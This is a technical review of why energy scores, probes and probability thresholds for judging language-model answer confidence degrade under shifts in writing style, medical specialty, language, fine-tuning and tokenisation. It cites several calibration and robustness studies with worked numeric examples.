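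A threshold can also fail because the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to 100 answers about kidneys, 90 of them right, and to 100 answers about joints, 70 of them right. It looks calibrated overall, but in a joint clinic it would be overconfident by 0.10. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups of inputs with this kind of hidden bias, using the answers of twelve language models on four benchmarks. Many models were overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others, although some had much the same bias throughout.

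### Why a fixed energy threshold is fragile

Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not fix and which could differ between fields. If a model assigns "yes" and "no" logits of 12 and 10 on a trivia question, and 9 and 7 on a question about a contract, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 both times. But the two-answer energy rises from −12.13 to −9.13, so a threshold of −10 would accept the first answer and reject the second.

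*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) notes, for image classifiers, that if no logit changes by more than some amount ε, energy can't change by more than ε. If all the logits shift by ε in the same direction, energy changes by the full ε and the probabilities stay the same. If "yes" instead rises by ε and "no" falls by ε, the gap between them changes by 2ε, and the probability may change more than the energy. So energy is the more fragile score only when the logits shift in the same direction by similar amounts.

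Probability thresholds can fail too, because a model may become less accurate in a new field without becoming less confident. Energy scores have the same weakness, and their level also shifts.

A shared shift in energy can be corrected without labels by subtracting the average energy in the new field, or by accepting the 80% of answers with the lowest energy there. Neither method guarantees an error rate. If only 60 of 100 answers are right and the system accepts 80, at least a quarter of the accepted answers must be wrong. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit, but it estimates those averages on familiar data, so the correction may not fit a field where the averages differ.

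Energy scores were originally meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, which can conflict with using them to detect errors. If unfamiliar inputs have higher energy in language models too, questions from a new field will generally have higher energy, even when the model answers them correctly. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions about kidney disease correctly, but only 50 of the 1,000 answers have energy low enough to pass a threshold set on general questions. At least 750 correct answers would then go to a reviewer.

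Resetting the threshold would help only if energy also separates right from wrong answers within the new field. Results on detecting unfamiliar text don't show whether it does. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used its own energy measure to separate clean text from text with typos in 80% of the words, setting a threshold at each layer of GPT-2. But a model may well answer a question correctly despite the typos.

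### Medical questions in four styles

The September 2026 probe study *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates different shifts most carefully. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto took 500 exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with one right and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes, and casual internet writing. Four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each answer was medically correct.

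The probes take as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The researchers trained them on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

| Test questions | Mean AUROC of the probes |
|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.775 |
| Patient's language | 0.728 |
| Casual writing | 0.696 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 |

AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 in the three other styles. It fell by only 0.031 when probes trained on seven specialties were tested on eight others. Changing the dataset had the largest effect, lowering AUROC by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21, to 0.561, on MedMCQA.

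The large drop on MedMCQA is hard to explain. Expanding 100 of its short questions into MedQA-style case descriptions left AUROC at 0.559, so the short questions were not the cause. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, AUROC rose to 0.727. Mishra and colleagues suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they also note that Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten questions and 0.52 on the original MedMCQA, so some of the drop may come from the loss of this length cue.

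The cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers varied widely with writing style. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. Still, keeping the cutoff at 0.5 lowered accuracy only modestly. Across the four models, switching from 0.5 to the best cutoff raised accuracy by about 5 points on average in the new styles, compared with 3 points in textbook style. These gains are somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the best cutoffs on the test questions. The loss of accuracy could be larger for a system that accepts only answers with very high scores.

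There is also some evidence that the best layer differed between styles. The average loss was 0.095 when the best layer was chosen separately for each style, and 0.160 when the layer was chosen on textbook questions alone. Part of this difference is luck, because picking the best of many layers on 200 test items makes the result look better than it is. Several neighbouring layers usually did about equally well, so the choice of layer probably matters less than these figures suggest.

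The most useful comparison for energy is with the outputs of the same models. The probability of "Yes", rescaled so that "Yes" and "No" sum to one, lost only 0.063 on average in the new styles. The probes beat it by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smaller models and roughly tied with it on the two larger ones. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the rescaled probability did slightly better than the probe for all four models. Agreement among repeated answers and the entropy of the output did clearly worse than the probes.

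So an ordinary yes/no probability worked at least as well as a trained readout of an earlier layer when the style changed. Energy from an earlier layer would have to outperform that probability in each style, not just the one used to choose the layer.

Mishra and colleagues also tried the probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama 3 8B, close to the results on Claude's imitations of patients, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller models. On surface measures, these questions differed more from the training text than MedMCQA did, so such measures can't reliably predict where a probe will fail.

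### Rewritten news articles

In the medical study, rewriting mostly made errors harder to rank. In their November 2026 study of news articles, Singh and colleagues found a more dangerous effect, in which models became wrong without becoming less confident. They had three open models choose between two letters, one for "real" and one for "fake", and applied the logit lens with the final normalisation at every layer. They used three collections of articles and swapped the meanings of the letters from article to article, so that a preference for "A" would not be mistaken for knowledge.

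On the original articles, the models were overconfident when the answer first emerged in the upper layers, but their confidence fell closer to their accuracy in the final layers. At the last layer, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 0.869 and an ECE of only 0.016 on one collection. Scores from an earlier layer of this model would have been more overconfident.

The attack rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of a tabloid. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, averaged over four versions of the attack, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Under the strongest version, every model did worse than guessing on every collection. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.869 to 0.371 on the collection where it had been well calibrated.

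Accuracy stayed near or below chance throughout the upper layers, while confidence remained around 0.95. Reading confidence from an earlier layer in this range would therefore have missed the problem too.

In a separate test, objective and neutral rewrites changed ECE by between −0.026 and 0.100, whereas sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.216 to 0.404. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, so the contrast may partly reflect how it writes in each style. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites might disrupt any task. Having the models identify the topic of the same articles would test this.

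The study reports accuracy and calibration but not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether correct answers still tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It also used only probabilities. Energy might rise on a strange mixture of tabloid style and serious news, which would give a useful warning. It could equally fall, because text written by one language model tends to be predictable, perhaps to other models too. Neither result follows from the energy formula.

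### Other languages

Multilingual tests provide the best evidence that confidence can be measured better at an earlier layer than at the final one. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested eight model families on exam questions in 15 languages and reading questions in 122 language variants. Llama 3's ECE on the exam questions was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the other languages.

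Zhou and colleagues measured calibration at each layer and found that in English it improved all the way to the last one. In most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from around layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and worsened towards the end. A developer who chose a layer based on English results would therefore choose the wrong one for most other languages. The researchers think the last layers adapt to English outputs because most of the later training was in English.

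The table compares several ways of measuring confidence on the exam questions, with results averaged over languages. Isotonic regression is the step-shaped recalibration curve described in the previous section. The researchers chose the layers using separate questions.

| Model and readout | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, final layer | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3, final layer with isotonic regression | 0.202 | 0.635 |
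| Llama 3, best single layer | 0.143 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3, average of layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.729 |
| Aya, final layer | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Aya, final layer with isotonic regression | 0.092 | 0.681 |
| Aya, best single layer | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| Aya, average of layers chosen for each language | 0.114 | 0.684 |

For Llama 3, using earlier layers improved both calibration and the ranking of answers, whereas recalibrating the final layer could not improve the ranking. But Llama 3 was underconfident in these languages, with an average confidence of 36.0% and an accuracy of 43.2%. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident. Its best single layer ranked answers slightly worse than its final layer, and was less well calibrated than the final layer after isotonic regression. These results support using earlier layers in new languages, but they don't show that doing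 so corrects overconfidence better than ordinary recalibration.

A layer that improves calibration in most languages can worsen it in English. When Llama 3 solved mathematics problems step by step, using the same earlier layer for every language instead of the final layer cut the average ECE in other languages from 0.384 to 0.251 but raised it in English from 0.148 to 0.176.

A probe's calibration can also differ between languages even when it ranks errors equally well in both. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes on a model's answers to French questions and applied them unchanged to five other languages. On open-ended exam questions with Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.72 in both English and Russian, compared with 0.78 in French. But its calibration error (ECE) was 0.24 in English and 0.42 in Russian, so someone using the probe in both languages would need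 a separate threshold for each.

Across all language pairs, ranking tended to transfer better between related languages, and calibration tended to transfer better between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. The second pattern doesn't fit the English and Russian results, since Qwen's accuracy in French (0.27) was closer to its accuracy in Russian (0.22) than in English (0.40). Kyriakou and colleagues also found that the middle layers contributed most to the probe. Removing later layers sometimes improved the probe's results in new languages, probably because it had learned something specific to French from those layers.

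### Adding scores from the output

Adding scores that mean much the same on every dataset might help a probe transfer if hidden states are too closely tied to one dataset. Ha and Vo (2025) tested this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*. Their probes took as input the hidden state of one middle layer at the last token of the answer. They then added four or five features from the output, such as the option probabilities and their entropy, and tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on.

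Adding the output features raised AUROC in 32 of 36 transfers. The largest gains came on questions with short written answers. The features raised AUROC from 0.669 to 0.782 when Ha and Vo trained a Llama 2 probe on SQuAD's reading questions and tested it on trivia. Transfers to or from SWAG, a test of common sense, stayed close to chance for Llama 2 with or without the extra features.

ECE rose in 30 of the same 36 transfers, so better ranking usually came with slightly worse calibration. This matters less than it seems, since some of the original probes had a low ECE only because they gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.5 and were right about half the time.

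The main tables don't include a predictor that uses only the output features, so it is unclear how much the hidden states still contributed. This matters because spilled energy, which is computed entirely from the output, also transferred between datasets better than probes did. ProbPlug transferred from spam to other tasks, but with smaller gains.

Energy could be another such feature, but it may depend more on the dataset than a probability does. A probe trained on trivia would be fitted to the energies typical of trivia. If energies are generally higher in contract law, the probe could mark every legal answer as doubtful. Subtracting each field's average energy would remove the overall difference between fields, but not the differences between questions within a field.

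### Specialised words in the question

A rare term may affect energy before the model begins to answer. Tokenisers keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces, so "fever" may be one token while "pheochromocytoma" becomes several. The model has to combine those pieces into the name of a disease. If it does this poorly, the hidden state at the end of the question may contain less evidence or lie further from the states it learned to turn into a "yes" or a "no".

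This mechanism is plausible, but its effect on energy is unmeasured and could go in either direction. A weakly represented term might lead to smaller logits and higher energy, which would be a useful warning. Or the model might answer based only on the familiar words around the term, giving a wrong answer with low energy.

The medical study suggests that rare terms don't always make errors harder to detect. In all 16 combinations of model and style, the probes separated right from wrong answers at least as well for rare diseases as for common ones. With Qwen2.5-7B and patients' language, AUROC was 0.880 for rare diseases and 0.748 for common ones. Mishra and colleagues suggest that distinctive words produce hidden states in which right and wrong answers are easier to separate. AUROC was also higher for kidney medicine, which has terms such as "creatinine", than for rheumatology, whose symptoms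 overlap with those of other fields.

The rare-disease result is tentative. Only 38 of the 500 questions were about rare diseases, and they were identified using a list of disease names, which favours questions containing a distinctive word. The difference exceeded its margin of error in only four of the 16 combinations, one of which used just four questions.

Abbreviations may lower AUROC more than long names do. Clinical notes had the lowest AUROC for every model, and they contain phrases such as "R-sided HF" for right-sided heart failure. But they also leave out whole sentences and give the model less text, so the study doesn't show that the abbreviations caused the low AUROC.

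Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it the vocabulary of a field. This training can also raise or lower the logits overall, which changes the energy scores. A threshold set before fine-tuning should therefore be tested again afterwards, even on the same questions.

Narasinh and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Stability Evaluation of Confidence Features Across Model and Data Variants*, measured how fine-tuning changed other confidence scores in procurement (choosing and managing suppliers). After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, its average correctness score on procurement questions rose from 0.35 to 0.49, but its average token probability fell from 0.79 to 0.55. A fixed probability threshold could have rejected more answers even though the model had improved. Among the fine-tuned model's procurement answers, token probability had almost no correlation with correctness (0.007).

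This is weak evidence about yes/no answers. The study tested one very small model on a few hundred questions that the researchers had written or selected themselves, and another language model judged the longer answers. Narasinh and Kondratiuk argue that fine-tuning pushed the probabilities of chosen tokens very high, but this explanation is doubtful because their results show that the average probability fell. They did not measure energy or use hidden states.

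### Which tokens count as the answer

Vocabulary size directly affects full-vocabulary energy. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000. If the logits were distributed in the same way in both models, the sum inside the logarithm would be about four times as large for Llama 3, and its energy would be lower by log 4, or about 1.39, without the model being any more confident.

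The drop is usually smaller for a confident answer, because one or two tokens dominate the sum. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes this explicit for classifiers by splitting the negative of the energy into the largest logit and a remainder from all the others:

−E = z_max + log(1 + Σ exp(z_v − z_max))

Here the sum runs over every token except the one with the largest logit. If the other logits are far below the largest, the remainder is close to zero and extra tokens hardly matter. In the table, every token except "yes" and "no" has a logit of −5.

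| Logits of "yes" and "no" | Two-answer energy | Full-vocabulary energy, 32,000 other tokens | Full-vocabulary energy, 128,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | −12.127 | −12.128 | −12.132 |
| 4 and 2 | −4.13 | −5.63 | −6.83 |

The longer list lowers energy by less than 0.004 in the first row and by 1.20 in the second, so it narrows the gap between strong and weak answers. Two-answer energy stays the same. In practice, a different vocabulary usually means a different model, whose logits may be at a different level anyway, so energy thresholds shouldn't carry over between models. Adding 5,000 tokens for medical terms to an existing vocabulary of 128,000 would matter much less, lowering energy by at most about 0.04 if the new tokens' logits resembled the others.

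A different weakness of two-answer energy is that it depends on how the model spells its answer. Suppose the score uses only "Yes" and "No", which have logits of 12 and 10. On a new set of questions written in lower case, "yes" and "no" get those logits instead, while the capitalised forms drop to 8 and 6. The two-answer energy rises from −12.13 to −8.13, although only the capitalisation has changed. The full-vocabulary energy on the new questions is about −12.15, because it includes both spellings.

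Including every accepted spelling in the sum, with and without capitals or a leading space, fixes this and brings the energy in this example back to about −12.15. The list of spellings needs checking in every new field and language, as the example of the Arabic option letters in the first section showed. A large difference between full-vocabulary and two-answer energy is a good warning sign because it means much of the probability is on tokens outside the list.

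| Change in the new data | Full-vocabulary energy | Two-answer energy |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses another spelling of "yes" | Hardly changes | Rises unless the list includes that spelling |
| The model prefers to start an explanation | May stay low, although the model has not answered | Rises if the logits of both answers fall |
| All logits shift together | Shifts by the same amount | Shifts by the same amount |

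These entries follow from the formulas and don't show which energy detects errors better. The best choice may depend on the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared scores that detect unfamiliar images using one logit or all of them, and no single choice suited every classifier. Reporting both energies for yes/no answers takes almost no extra computation.

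Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison using probabilities. They measured confidence once over the full vocabulary and once over only the two answer letters. The large effects of rewriting differed by at most about 0.05 between the two measures.

Specialised labels can also distort the scores, for example when a system answers "benign" or "malignant" instead of "no" or "yes". If the tokeniser keeps "benign" whole but splits "malignant" into "mal" and "ignant", the logit of "mal" also reflects words such as "malformed". Adding up scores over both pieces would count two tokens for "malignant" and one for "benign", so the score could separate the two labels instead of right and wrong answers. Asking for "yes" or "no" avoids these problems if each word is a single token.

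The wording of a yes/no question still matters. "Is the tumour malignant?" and "Is the tumour benign?" call for opposite answers, so a model that leans towards "yes" will lean towards a different diagnosis each time. The probes in the medical study had a related problem with negation. One gave a score of almost zero to a correct statement that a drug was "not likely" to have caused a patient's symptoms. Asking each question both ways would show whether low energy goes with the same diagnosis both times or just with the same answer word.
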